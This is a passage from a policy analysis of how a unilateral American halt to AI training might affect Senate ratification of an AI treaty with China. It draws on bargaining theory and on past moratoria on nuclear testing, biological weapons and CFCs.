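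Elections can also constrain a leader when no legislature votes on the deal. According to *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), hawkish leaders' apparent bargaining advantage can work against them if voters judge candidates by their expected future actions. Hawks may then reject deals that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases may accept worse deals than doves would. One plausible reason is that voters who support a leader for being tough in future talks have less reason to do so once the talks are over.

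Most early models constrained only one side. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) modeled negotiators who both faced constraints at home. When one was heavily constrained and the other's constraint was low or medium, the heavily constrained negotiator got a better deal than if neither had been constrained, and the other got a worse one. When the two sides lacked full information, this result could reverse completely. In one possible outcome, delay left both sides worse off than if neither had been constrained, but incomplete information did not always remove the advantage.

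In most of these models, legislators compare a deal only with the fallback. If they dread the fallback, they will ratify almost anything, so a negotiator cannot use them as an excuse to refuse concessions. In Humphreys's *Strategic Ratification*, a rejection instead leads to another round of talks. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and a ratifier has to approve any deal. Everyone prefers any deal to permanent failure and dislikes delay, but the ratifier can still turn down an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one next round. Humphreys found that a ratifier whose preferences lean towards a negotiator's own side helps that negotiator, except in some cases where the negotiators are very impatient and the matter in dispute is hard to divide.

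Humphreys's simplest example is the division of a dollar. The ratifier receives a tiny part of one negotiator's share, and the other negotiator makes the first offer. Suppose both negotiators value a dollar received one round later at 90 cents. By his formulas, the negotiator who responds to the first offer gets about 47 cents if he needs no approval. If he needs approval from a more patient ratifier, who values next round's dollar at 99 cents, the offer rises to about 91 cents, because the other negotiator is in effect bargaining with the ratifier. A ratifier who is no more patient than the responding negotiator makes no difference.

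Humphreys also found that the effect depends on what the legislators object to. A negotiator gains from legislators with extreme views on the issues that divide the two governments. On issues where the governments agree, dissenting legislators are a liability, because the other government can win their approval with concessions that do nothing for the negotiator. Senators who wanted more inspections in China than the president did might therefore help him in AI talks. If the senators objected instead to an international council that both governments wanted, Beijing could satisfy them by agreeing to weaken it, and the president would gain nothing.

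Schelling's tactic works only if the opponent believes the constraint is real, would still rather concede than see the talks fail, and can meet the legislature's demands. Otherwise, the constraint mostly raises the chance of breakdown.

### Negotiating records

During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. President Carter wrote to Omar Torrijos, Panama's leader, that further American concessions would seriously threaten Senate approval. Panama could check the warning, since the two-thirds rule is in the U.S. Constitution. But Torrijos's own weakness helped Panama. According to Putnam, the Americans calculated in 1977 that delay endangered Torrijos's position, and that Panama without him would most likely be impossible to negotiate with. Because both leaders were under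 pressure at home, it is hard to say how much either one's troubles changed the final terms.

A weak Italian government used the same tactic in the 1954 talks over Trieste, a city that Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed. It said two or three times that it could lose the election unless the talks produced something in its favour, and the British negotiator later recalled that this "almost always took a trick". The political scientist Sophie Meunier and her co-authors credited the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to its unusual institutions, which limit what its negotiators can give away.

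Domestic pressure can also weaken a negotiator who wants a deal less than the public does. In the early 1970s the politically active American public was more eager than the Nixon administration for a negotiated end to the Vietnam War, and Putnam thought this clearly affected the agreement reached in Paris. A halt could put a president in the same position. If layoffs and falling share prices made Americans impatient for a treaty that would bring China under the same limits, Beijing could wait and ask for more.

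Putnam chose most of these cases to illustrate his theory, and some of the evidence comes from negotiators' own recollections, which probably overrepresent tactics that worked. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collects eleven studies on subjects including nuclear missiles in Europe, human rights in Argentina and Guatemala, and loans from the International Monetary Fund. It also covers failures, such as the World Economic Conference of 1933. It argues that international bargains can collapse when negotiators ignore domestic constituencies. A negotiator who treats a hostile legislature only as an excuse to refuse concessions runs that risk, because the legislature still has to vote on the treaty.

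### The Bonn summit and help from abroad

Foreign pressure played a different part at the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where Western governments and Japan argued about how to revive the world economy. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and Carter promised to end price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Putnam found that in each country a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was too weak to win alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant about a stimulus he privately favoured. During the preparations, American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder to cut oil imports.

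Carter needed the Germans to believe that he could not end price controls at once but could do so later. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit, and then talked at length with Schmidt about his own political problems. Schmidt came to accept that Carter could not decontrol prices immediately but could do so by 1981. Putnam called this a "kinky" win-set, meaning that the proposed deal is sure to be approved but a deal slightly better for the other side would probably be rejected. Negotiators want the other side to believe they have such a win-set because they can then refuse further concessions without casting doubt on the deal itself.

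Germany and Japan kept their promises more than six months before Carter acted on oil, but he still kept his. In April 1979 he chose gradual decontrol, which would bring American oil prices up to world levels by October 1981. Congress had continued to block the policy, but he could carry it out by administrative action. A president could not bypass Congress this way for an AI treaty that needed 67 Senate votes and a law to carry it out. Putnam thought the governments very probably would not have made the same changes without the summit, though he admitted that this is hard to prove.

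Bonn's outcome depended on each government having allies inside the others. Outsiders can also try to create such support. In 1977 the IMF's first demands for austerity in Italy angered the unions and left-wing parties. The IMF's negotiator consulted them directly and recast the programme around long-term investment and recovery, while keeping the short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version at first, but their support collapsed when the party's moderate and doctrinaire factions quarrelled.

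Putnam expected negotiators to help each other win ratification quite often, since neither gains from a deal that the other cannot ratify. His rule that side payments should go to undecided legislators also applies to concessions from abroad. If a few undecided senators cared mostly about protection for whistleblowers in Chinese laboratories, a Chinese concession on that point could win more votes than a lower ceiling on training. Beijing would have to be discreet, though, because pressure from an adversary can provoke resistance.

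Such help requires each side to understand the other's politics, and the negotiators at Bonn usually misunderstood them. Most American officials did not grasp the game Schmidt was playing at home. Negotiators in a contest over AI would probably misread each other at least as badly.

### What a president could credibly say after a halt

No president has negotiated with an AI halt in force, so this question has to be answered from bargaining theory rather than experience. A president who had told the country that further training could be catastrophic could not easily threaten Beijing with resuming it. Schelling described a man who knocks on a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. The man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A president who had just stopped an entire industry for safety would look far too careful to carry out such a threat.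 Chinese leaders would conclude that he was bluffing, or that he had never believed his own warnings.

Congress could make the threat to restart training more believable. Senators who think the danger is exaggerated would restart it willingly, and the president could truthfully say that he might not be able to stop them. This is probably the best reason to think that opposition to a halt could help a treaty, because opponents can make a threat that the halt's supporters cannot.

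How far Beijing believed the president's claim that domestic opposition tied his hands would depend on the halt's legal form. If the halt rested on an emergency order, he could hardly make that claim. If it rested on a permanent statute, Chinese negotiators would ask why he did not promise to veto a repeal. His claim would be strongest if the statute had an expiry date or a clause ending the halt unless China reciprocated, because the halt would then end automatically unless Congress voted to continue it. That is close to Schelling's executive bound by a law that Congress will not change in time.

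A believable threat helps a negotiator only if the other side wants to avoid what is threatened. The threat of a renewed race would weaken with each month of talks because the American lead would shrink during the halt, though Chinese leaders might still fear an aggrieved American industry that restarted with better chips.

American negotiators could credibly insist on inspections of Chinese data centres if 34 senators had said publicly that they would reject any treaty without them, because Chinese diplomats could count the statements, as Panama could during the canal treaty talks. The president would be less convincing if he claimed that Congress could never accept a strict ceiling on training, because Congress would just have imposed one at home without asking for anything in return. A halt would take away some of the negotiators' excuses, but not those about inspection, sovereignty and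 military secrets.

Beijing would also want to know whether the United States would keep its side of a treaty. Evidence that Congress might end the halt is also evidence that the Senate might reject the treaty, or that the House might refuse to pass the law needed to enforce it. Putnam pointed out that a government that doubts the other side's ability to ratify will ask for more in return, and that it has reason to exaggerate its doubts. A president who emphasized his weakness in Congress could therefore end up with worse terms. Carter avoided this at Bonn by specifying what his opponents could block and what he could still deliver.

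The halt would also change the range of possible deals. In the earlier numerical example, let Y be the United States and X be China. With American companies idle, many senators would accept a worse treaty than before, and the least the Senate would approve might fall from 40 to 20, although senators who preferred a lone halt would push that minimum up. With its rival already halted, China might lower the most it would concede from 60 to 45. The possible deals would then lie between 20 and 45 instead of between 40 and 60. A Senate that insisted on 55 would have improved the terms before the halt, but afterwards the same demand would end the talks, while insisting on 35 would still improve the terms.

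A negotiator's share also depends on patience. In Humphreys's model of dividing a dollar, suppose China makes the first offer and both sides initially value next round's dollar at 90 cents. If a halt makes Americans more anxious about delay, so that they value it at only 80 cents, the American share falls from about 47 cents to about 29, and equally anxious senators do nothing to raise it. Even 29 cents may be optimistic, because the model assumes that permanent failure is the worst outcome for everyone, which would be false if Chinese leaders preferred a lone American halt to a treaty.

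### Rallying hawks for leverage

A president who wanted more leverage than Congress already gave him might try to stir up domestic opposition. Putnam's examples of this tactic include holding a strike vote, talking about a "missile gap", and denouncing unfair trade practices abroad. He warns that a public rallied in these ways may refuse a later compromise.

Suppose a president says for a year that China hides its training runs and that only unlimited inspections, including of military sites, would make a treaty worth signing. He privately hopes for inspections of large civilian data centres. China offers that, and he accepts. Senators who have spent the year repeating his argument now have to tell voters that much weaker inspections are enough. Some refuse, and the treaty fails on terms they might have approved a year earlier. Schelling's union leaders face the same danger. If they convince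 their members that the company can pay $2 and then come back with $1.80, the members may reject the deal.

The president's speeches would also give the halted companies arguments against his treaty that sounded patriotic rather than self-interested. If the margin in the Senate were only three votes, as in the earlier example, the companies could defeat the treaty by persuading just a few senators.

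Putnam mentions that a government can also prove a deal is unacceptable by submitting it for ratification and letting it fail. That would be expensive for a country whose own companies were idle while the talks restarted. The failed vote could also persuade Chinese leaders that the Senate would reject any treaty.

A president can point to senators' existing distrust of Chinese promises without adding to it, since Chinese negotiators can learn those senators' views in private. Schelling observed that two sides who both fear a stalemate may agree to keep their talks secret, because a negotiator who stakes his reputation on an offer needs an audience. Talks about an industry this large would be hard to keep secret. But a president could bring two or three sceptical senators into the negotiations early, much as Carter sent Byrd to Bonn, and let them explain what they would need to vote yes. Chinese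 negotiators would hear the limits from the people who set them, and those senators would find it awkward to oppose a text that met their conditions.

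## Weapons restraint before a treaty: test bans and biological weapons

The Senate has voted on weapons treaties that came after the United States had already restrained itself. In 1958, 1963 and 1992 the country stopped some or all nuclear tests before any treaty required it to, and in 1969 it gave up biological weapons. The decisions from 1963 on each led to a Senate vote on a treaty, and senators approved two of the treaties and rejected the other.

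### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats discussed a permanent ban in Geneva. The halt was not binding, and no inspectors verified it. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though it did not. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 with a long series that included the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The United States restarted underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April. The Geneva talks had produced no treaty for the Senate to vote on.

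American hawks concluded that Moscow had used the pause to prepare. A test series of that size takes months to organise, and the United States had nothing comparable ready. President Kennedy largely agreed. In March 1962 he told the country that it should never again offer an uninspected moratorium, but in June 1963 he offered a narrower one.

### Kennedy's halt and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

In a speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. He also said the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not, and presented this halt as a sign of good faith. The halt was a statement of policy that he could have reversed at any time, and it didn't cover underground tests. The lack of inspectors mattered less than it had in 1958, because fallout from an atmospheric explosion drifts far beyond the country that set it off, where other states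 can detect it.

The negotiators in Moscow began on 15 July and finished in only ten days, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. They agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 to 1, though Time reported that several senators in the majority reserved the right to change their minds. On 24 September the full Senate approved it by 80 to 19.

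The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had made their support depend on four safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. Kennedy repeated his commitment to these safeguards in a letter to Senate leaders before the vote. The second and third look like a response to 1961, since they would have kept another Soviet resumption from catching the United States unprepared.

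The safeguards also gave hawks a reason to vote for the treaty, since rejecting it might have left them with the halt alone. Without the treaty, Kennedy would probably have kept his halt going as long as the Soviet Union refrained, and he would have had less reason to pay for more underground tests.

Other circumstances also favoured the treaty. One speaker in the floor debate (transcript filed as the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1963) said that all but one of the committee's witnesses believed the United States had nuclear superiority. Freezing one kind of testing looked less risky to senators who thought the United States was ahead. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) describes Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, as a crucial endorser. The Senate voted only fifteen weeks after the halt began, which left little time for anyone to organise against it,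 and no company had lost a market because of it.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

President Nixon went further than Kennedy. On 25 November 1969 he unconditionally renounced all methods of biological warfare, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He limited the American programme to defensive research such as immunisation and ordered the Defense Department to plan the disposal of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce.

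Nixon renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons. He kept the stockpile for retaliation, so hawks retained the weapons they considered more useful than biological ones. Moscow wanted a single treaty on both kinds of weapon, while the United States backed a British draft on biological weapons alone. American diplomats argued that armies had used chemical weapons in modern wars, and that states would not give up their deterrent without reliable assurance that others had done so.

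The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons on 30 March 1971, sixteen months after Nixon's renunciation. The U.S. Department of State's official history, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, records that Canada, Sweden and Britain followed the American example by declaring that they had no such weapons and would not make any. It gives no reason for the Soviet change of position. Nixon's decision may have contributed, but the timing alone cannot show that it did.

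Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and Nixon sent it to the Senate that August, where it waited 28 months. The Foreign Relations Committee held it back because of a dispute over the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Leading senators wanted the administration to accept that the protocol also covered herbicides and tear gas, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam. The senators who caused the delay were asking for more restraint, and they could wait because the American biological programme had already ended and nothing urgent depended on the vote. Legislators in the invented Senate who already have the halt they want would be expected to behave similarly.

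President Ford's administration tried again in late 1974, and on 16 December the Senate approved the convention by 90 to 0, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117*. Ford signed the ratification in January 1975. In April he issued an order renouncing certain wartime uses of herbicides and riot-control agents, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*.

The convention added almost nothing to what Nixon had already done in the United States, but it bound the Soviet Union for the first time, so hawks had good reason to vote for it. Its enforcement was weak, however, because it set up no inspections and sent complaints to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had kept up a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the convention. People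 who argue today that a halt followed by an easy treaty can restrain only one side can cite this example.

### The 1992 moratorium and the 1999 vote

Congress, not the president, started the third halt to nuclear tests. A law that President George H. W. Bush signed in 1992 stopped testing for nine months, allowed a limited number of tests after that, and banned all tests from October 1996 unless another country tested. It also called for negotiations on a permanent ban. President Clinton extended the moratorium and never conducted the tests the law allowed. The United States did not resume testing even after India and Pakistan tested in 1998.

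The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, prohibited all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It provided for a worldwide network of monitoring stations and for on-site inspections at short notice. Clinton sent it to the Senate in September 1997. Senator Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until Clinton had submitted two unrelated treaties, including the Kyoto climate agreement.

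*How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) is an account by a supporter of the treaty. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators demanded hearings. Republican opponents led by Senator Jon Kyl had meanwhile been counting votes in private, and by the end of September they had 42 commitments to vote no, eight more than they needed. The majority leader, Trent Lott, then offered the Democrats a quick vote with very little debate. They accepted, and within days they realised they would lose.

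Clinton asked for a postponement, and 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter supporting one. But the Senate could change its schedule only by unanimous consent, and a few of the treaty's firmest opponents refused it. When Lott moved to return to the treaty on 13 October, the motion passed by 55 to 45 with every Republican in favour, including those who had signed the letter. That evening 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it and one answered "present", according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). The treaty fell 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Only four Republican senators voted for it, although Kimball cites a poll from that June in which 80 per cent of Republicans wanted the Senate to approve it.

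The opponents mainly objected that the United States could not be sure its ageing weapons would work without test explosions, and that other countries might cheat undetected. The United States had not conducted a nuclear test for seven years, but six former defence secretaries urged the Senate to "preserve the right of this nation to conduct nuclear tests" in a letter that Kyl read into the Congressional Record on 8 October 1999.

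### Did the moratorium make rejection cheap?

Many senators who voted against the treaty did not want to resume testing. According to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), a State Department summary written two days after the vote, Republican opponents generally agreed that the moratorium should continue. Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, saw "no technical urgency" to test. Senator Thad Cochran also wanted to keep the moratorium. The day after the vote, Clinton announced that the United States would continue to refrain from testing. George W. Bush, then the leading Republican candidate for president, supported the moratorium but not the treaty, according to a spokesperson quoted by Kimball.

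These senators could reject the treaty and keep nearly everything they liked about the existing situation. The United States would not test, but it could start again if a warhead developed a fault. The other established nuclear powers, Russia, China, Britain and France, had also joined the moratorium, as Clinton noted in a statement published by the Acronym Institute. In the terms of the invented Senate, the fallback was a halt on both sides that either could end, and many Republicans preferred that to a permanent ban.

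The moratorium does not fully explain the treaty's rejection. Kyl and others thought the treaty would damage American security and would probably have opposed it, perhaps more strongly, if the United States had still been testing. Without the 1992 law, there might have been no treaty. Partisan hostility mattered too, and Kimball thought the vote may have had more to do with Clinton's handling of the Monica Lewinsky scandal than with nuclear policy. He also blamed Clinton for starting his campaign for the treaty far too late.

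Rejecting the test ban treaty also had drawbacks. *What Went Wrong*, published by the Arms Control Association, which supports arms control, lists the loss of access to the treaty's monitoring and inspections, and of the standing to press other countries not to test. Sixty-two senators signed in favor of delaying the vote, which suggests that many expected an outright defeat to do some damage. But foreign policy analysts told the Los Angeles Times, in *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*, that a foreign arms race was unlikely to follow. Even a yes vote would not have put the treaty into force, because India and Pakistan had not signed it and China and Russia had not ratified it. China still has not ratified it.

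The moratorium probably made it less risky for senators in the middle to vote no, but their reasons for doing so were partisanship and doubts about the weapons. For AI, this effect would matter most if an American halt had already led China to slow down informally, because the more China had slowed, the less senators would fear from rejecting the treaty. If Chinese companies had kept going, rejection would leave the United States halted alone, a situation no senator faced in 1999.

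### The ratification premium

Political scientists have long debated whether it "takes a Nixon to go to China", meaning that voters and legislators trust a hawk more than a dove to make peace with an enemy. Kreps and colleagues argue that doves can also make peace agreements but must give up more to get them ratified. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium.

Their model starts with a trade-off. A country that devotes a share *m* of its resources to the military has 1 − *m* left for everything else. If its adversary's share is *f*, it receives a portion *m* ÷ (*m* + *f*) of whatever the two compete over, such as influence. Each politician's satisfaction is then

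(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *f*),

where *g* is the weight that the politician puts on the competition. Hawks have a high *g*. Doves have a low one, and a sufficiently dovish president would like to cut military effort even if the adversary did nothing.

The president and a few expert senators know whether the adversary will keep its promises, but most senators do not. Suppose, for example, that both countries now spend 0.25, and a treaty would lower the American share to 0.15 and the adversary's to 0.20. If the adversary cheats, it keeps spending 0.25.

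| | No treaty | Treaty, adversary complies | Treaty, adversary cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dovish president (*g* = 0.64) | 1.070 | 1.124 | 1.090 |
| Middle senator (*g* = 1) | 1.250 | 1.279 | 1.225 |
| Hawkish expert (*g* = 1.44) | 1.470 | 1.467 | 1.390 |

The middle senator wants the treaty only if the adversary complies. The president gains whether or not the adversary complies, so the senator learns nothing from his signature about whether it will. If the president had the middle senator's values, he would sign only when he expected compliance, and his signature would be enough to reassure the senator.

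The hawkish expert could settle the question, but in this example he slightly prefers no treaty even if the adversary complies. The president can offer him a side payment, usually more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover. A payment worth just over 0.003 to the expert is enough if the adversary will comply, but he would need about 0.08 if the adversary will cheat. The president would not pay that much for a treaty the adversary will break, which is worth only 0.02 to him. Senators who see the expert accept a modest payment can therefore infer that the treaty is safe, even though they know the president bought the endorsement.

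Kreps and colleagues tested this argument on two pairs of arms treaties with Moscow. In each pair, a Republican president signed one treaty and a Democrat signed the other.

The first pair came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Nixon signed the SALT I agreements in 1972, and the Senate approved each by 88 to 2. He gave the Joint Chiefs money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later wrote that the administration was "determined to do [these things] anyway". This was a small concession because Nixon wanted the weapons himself.

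Jimmy Carter began his presidency by promising progress towards a world without nuclear weapons. He cancelled the B-1 bomber, and in June 1979 he signed SALT II. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the cancellation "politically costly", because critics took it as proof that the president was practising "unilateral" arms control. Of the episodes in the article, this one most resembles the case of a president who halts AI and then asks hawks to trust his treaty.

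Carter failed to win over Jackson or Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate. He then turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators respected for his knowledge of defence. Carter had requested a real increase of 3 per cent in the defence budget, but Nunn and two colleagues asked for real increases of at least 4 to 5 per cent. Carter resisted for months, and on 12 December he announced an increase of about 4 per cent. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on a vote. One historian of the debate thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted that August.

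The second pair began with George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002, which cut deployed nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 and relied on an older treaty's inspections. Senator John Kerry called it flimsy, but no senator voted against it. Barack Obama's New START treaty of 2010 set a somewhat lower limit of 1,550 and met strong Republican opposition. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president who believed in abolishing nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator.

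When Obama submitted New START in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal, which he said was more than he wanted to spend. Other Republicans had in effect left the decision to Kyl, and Obama's officials contacted him at least thirty times over fifteen months to win his support. In November, after Republican gains in the midterm elections, Obama added $4.1 billion. Kyl withdrew his support anyway. The White House kept the money on offer and won over Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, along with former Republican secretaries of state. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 to 26, with about a third of the voting Republicans in favour.

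Kyl's withdrawal shows a weakness in buying endorsements. Kreps and colleagues point out that an endorser cannot credibly promise not to ask for more after the president has signed. A president whose country had halted its AI companies would be especially vulnerable to such demands, because the country would lose something with every month of haggling.

The cases fit the theory, but there are only four, and they differ in more than the president's party. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and Bush had been able to rely on inspections under an older treaty that expired in 2009. Obama also accepted that the arsenal needed modernising, so not all of the $85 billion was a concession to win votes. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that opposition based on conviction looks the same in their model as opposition based on party loyalty. If party loyalty was the main reason, a Republican president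 would have an easier time because Republicans were more willing to support him, regardless of what he knew about Moscow.

The 1999 vote supports the theory's claims about endorsers. Clinton had promised safeguards and an expensive programme to maintain warheads without explosions. But he had no hawkish Republican to vouch for the treaty, and Richard Lugar, whom colleagues regarded as an authority on arms control, came out against it on 7 October. International Information Programs reported at the time that the treaty's already slim chances had fallen further. The scheduling agreement also left almost no room for amendments. Two years earlier, the Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 only after attaching 28 conditions, according to the White House's *Presidential message to the Senate* (1997).

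### What an early halt does to the premium

An early halt could raise the premium. A president who stops American AI development without waiting for China has shown that he wants restraint whether or not China complies. In the model, a dovish president's signature is uninformative for the same reason, so senators would need other evidence that China would keep its promises. A halt would give less of this impression if it depended on Chinese restraint, as Kennedy's depended on Soviet restraint, or if the president had a hawkish record. Nixon, who had such a record, gave up biological weapons unconditionally and does not seem to have lost any votes on the convention as a result.

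The model doesn't fully cover a halt that Congress itself imposes. Kreps and colleagues assume that the pivotal senator would not cut military effort alone, since otherwise there would be no need for a treaty. If 60 senators had voted for an AI halt, some of them would have accepted restraint without Chinese compliance and might not need a hawk to reassure them. But ratification would still take 67 votes, so at least seven senators who had opposed the halt would have to vote for the treaty.

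These senators would probably want more military strength in exchange for their votes. Arms treaties leave plenty of room for this, because a treaty on missiles does not limit submarines or bombers, and Moscow seems not to have objected to the extra spending that Carter and Obama offered. An AI treaty leaves less room, because an exemption for military training runs would undo it. The same run can produce a system for an army or a business. The president could instead offer conventional weapons, more intelligence work on Chinese data centres, or an equivalent of the 1963 safeguards, such as secure government facilities that could restart training quickly if China cheated. Beijing might see that last offer as preparation for a breakout.

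### Comparing the cases

The cases differ most usefully in what the treaty demanded beyond the existing restraint.

| Earlier restraint | What the treaty added for the United States | What hawks kept or gained | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium on all tests, 1958 | No treaty | Resumed tests after 1961 | No vote |
| Atmospheric test halt, 1963 | A binding promise in place of a policy | Underground tests and four safeguards | Approved 80–19 |
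| Biological weapons renunciation, 1969 | Almost nothing | Chemical weapons and defensive research | Approved 90–0 |
| B-1 cancellation, 1977 | Limits on long-range nuclear forces | Promise of a larger defence budget | No vote |
| Moratorium on all tests, 1992 | Permanence and inspections | Maintenance of warheads without explosions | Rejected 48–51 |

In both successes, the United States had already given up most of what the treaty prohibited, and hawks kept something they valued more. In 1999 it had also given up what the treaty prohibited, but ratification would have removed the option to resume testing, and hawks had no other way to test a weapon. An AI treaty like MIRI's draft would fall somewhere between these cases. After a domestic halt, its ceiling on training would add little to the limits the country had already accepted, but foreign inspectors and an international council would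 add a good deal.

Five cases cannot establish this pattern, since many other things changed between them. The successes came in the 1960s and 1970s, when both parties had hawkish and dovish wings, and the one outright defeat came during a bitter partisan fight. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, polarisation also makes ratification harder, particularly for Democrats. The cases also cannot show how the Senate would have voted without the earlier restraint, which is the comparison that matters most for AI.

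### Where AI differs

The government ran the nuclear testing and biological weapons programs, so Kennedy and Nixon could stop them by instructing their own departments. The contractors who did the work had no product to sell to the public. A halt to AI training would restrict private companies with customers and investors, and those companies could sue, lobby and support candidates to oppose it.

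Kreps and colleagues doubt that their argument extends to every field. Few interest groups lobby on arms control, so a president needs to satisfy only a handful of experts in the Senate. On trade, many groups lobby and supply legislators with information, so the president has more people to win over and less of an advantage. AI seems much closer to trade. A senator who wanted to know whether an AI treaty was safe could ask several companies as well as the Joint Chiefs, and most of the companies would have a financial interest in the answer.

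An AI treaty would also attract more public attention than New START did. Shortly before the New START vote, 83 per cent of Americans surveyed by Pew had heard little or nothing about the treaty, so Obama and a few senators could bargain without much interference from voters. An AI halt would already have made the subject familiar, and hawks in both parties would have taken public positions before any treaty text existed.

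The three test halts did not require the United States to give up any weapons it already had. Its arsenal continued to deter attack whether or not anyone tested, and a few years without tests did not allow another country to overtake it. A unilateral AI halt could cause the United States to lose its lead, which gives the halt's opponents a stronger case for repeal than any critic of a test moratorium had.

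Verification is probably the hardest difference to overcome. Negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty partly because other countries could not reliably detect them from outside. In 1999 opponents doubted that even a worldwide network of stations could catch small underground tests. A training run produces no fallout or seismic signal, so inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are computing. Negotiators could follow Kennedy's approach of banning only what both sides could detect by limiting only the largest data centres, but they would have to keep lowering the limit as training became more efficient.

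## Regulation before a treaty: CFCs, greenhouse gases and toxic chemicals

Environmental and chemical treaties are a better guide than arms control treaties to how a halted industry might behave, because they restrict private companies with products to sell. Some American companies that already faced rules at home asked the Senate to approve a treaty that would impose the same rules on their foreign competitors. Others fought to repeal domestic rules or stopped Congress from passing them.

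### The coalition behind exported rules

In *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre studied which American rules on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries the United States had tried to extend to other countries, and how successfully. Her explanation is that former opponents form an alliance, because environmentalists want a rule to protect more of the resource and the companies that must obey it want their foreign competitors to pay the same costs.

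*Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (DeSombre, 1995) describes a sequence that matters for a halt, in which industry often fights a rule when environmentalists first propose it and joins them only once the rule is in force. In the late 1980s, for example, the federal government told American shrimpers to fit their nets with devices that let sea turtles escape, and some blockaded ports in protest. In 1989 Congress barred shrimp imports from countries that did not protect turtles to a comparable standard.

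DeSombre counted 13 American laws that restrict imports to push other countries into conservation. Her list includes only cases where the alliance won, so it can't be used to tell how often regulated companies sought repeal instead. These laws are also ordinary statutes, not treaties. Halted AI companies could likewise ask Congress to keep Chinese AI products out of the American market, which would need far fewer than 67 votes in the Senate. That would protect their sales at home but wouldn't slow AI training in China, so safety advocates would get little from it.

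Suppose a company is choosing whether to campaign for a treaty or for repeal. It values having no rule anywhere at 1, a treaty that also binds its competitors at *v*, and a rule that binds it alone at 0. If a repeal campaign would succeed with probability *r* and a treaty campaign with probability *t*, the company does better to back the treaty when *t* × *v* is greater than *r*. With *v* at 0.5, the treaty campaign has to be more than twice as likely to succeed as the repeal campaign. With *v* at 0.9, it only has to be slightly more likely. A real company can pay for both campaigns at once, but it would still spend more on the one with the higher expected return.

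### From the aerosol ban to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. On 17 March 1978 three US federal agencies banned CFC propellants in all but essential aerosols. The Federal Register (1993) records that aerosols had made up more than half of American CFC consumption, and that the ban cut CFC use in aerosols by about 95 per cent.

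The ban cost industry little. When it took effect in October, the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) noted that many producers had already switched to other gases or to pumps. Before the ban, emissions from aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

The next proposal would have cost more. In April 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced plans to freeze all CFC production at 1979 levels, according to a New Jersey Institute of Technology timeline, *Additional Dates of Interest*. That year DuPont, the largest producer, started a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, according to SourceWatch's page of that name, which is hostile to the company. After Ronald Reagan became president, DuPont suspended its research on alternatives, and the Alliance was still calling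 the science too uncertain in 1986. The first American restrictions had therefore led the industry to organise against further ones, and for about six years nobody in it pressed for a treaty.

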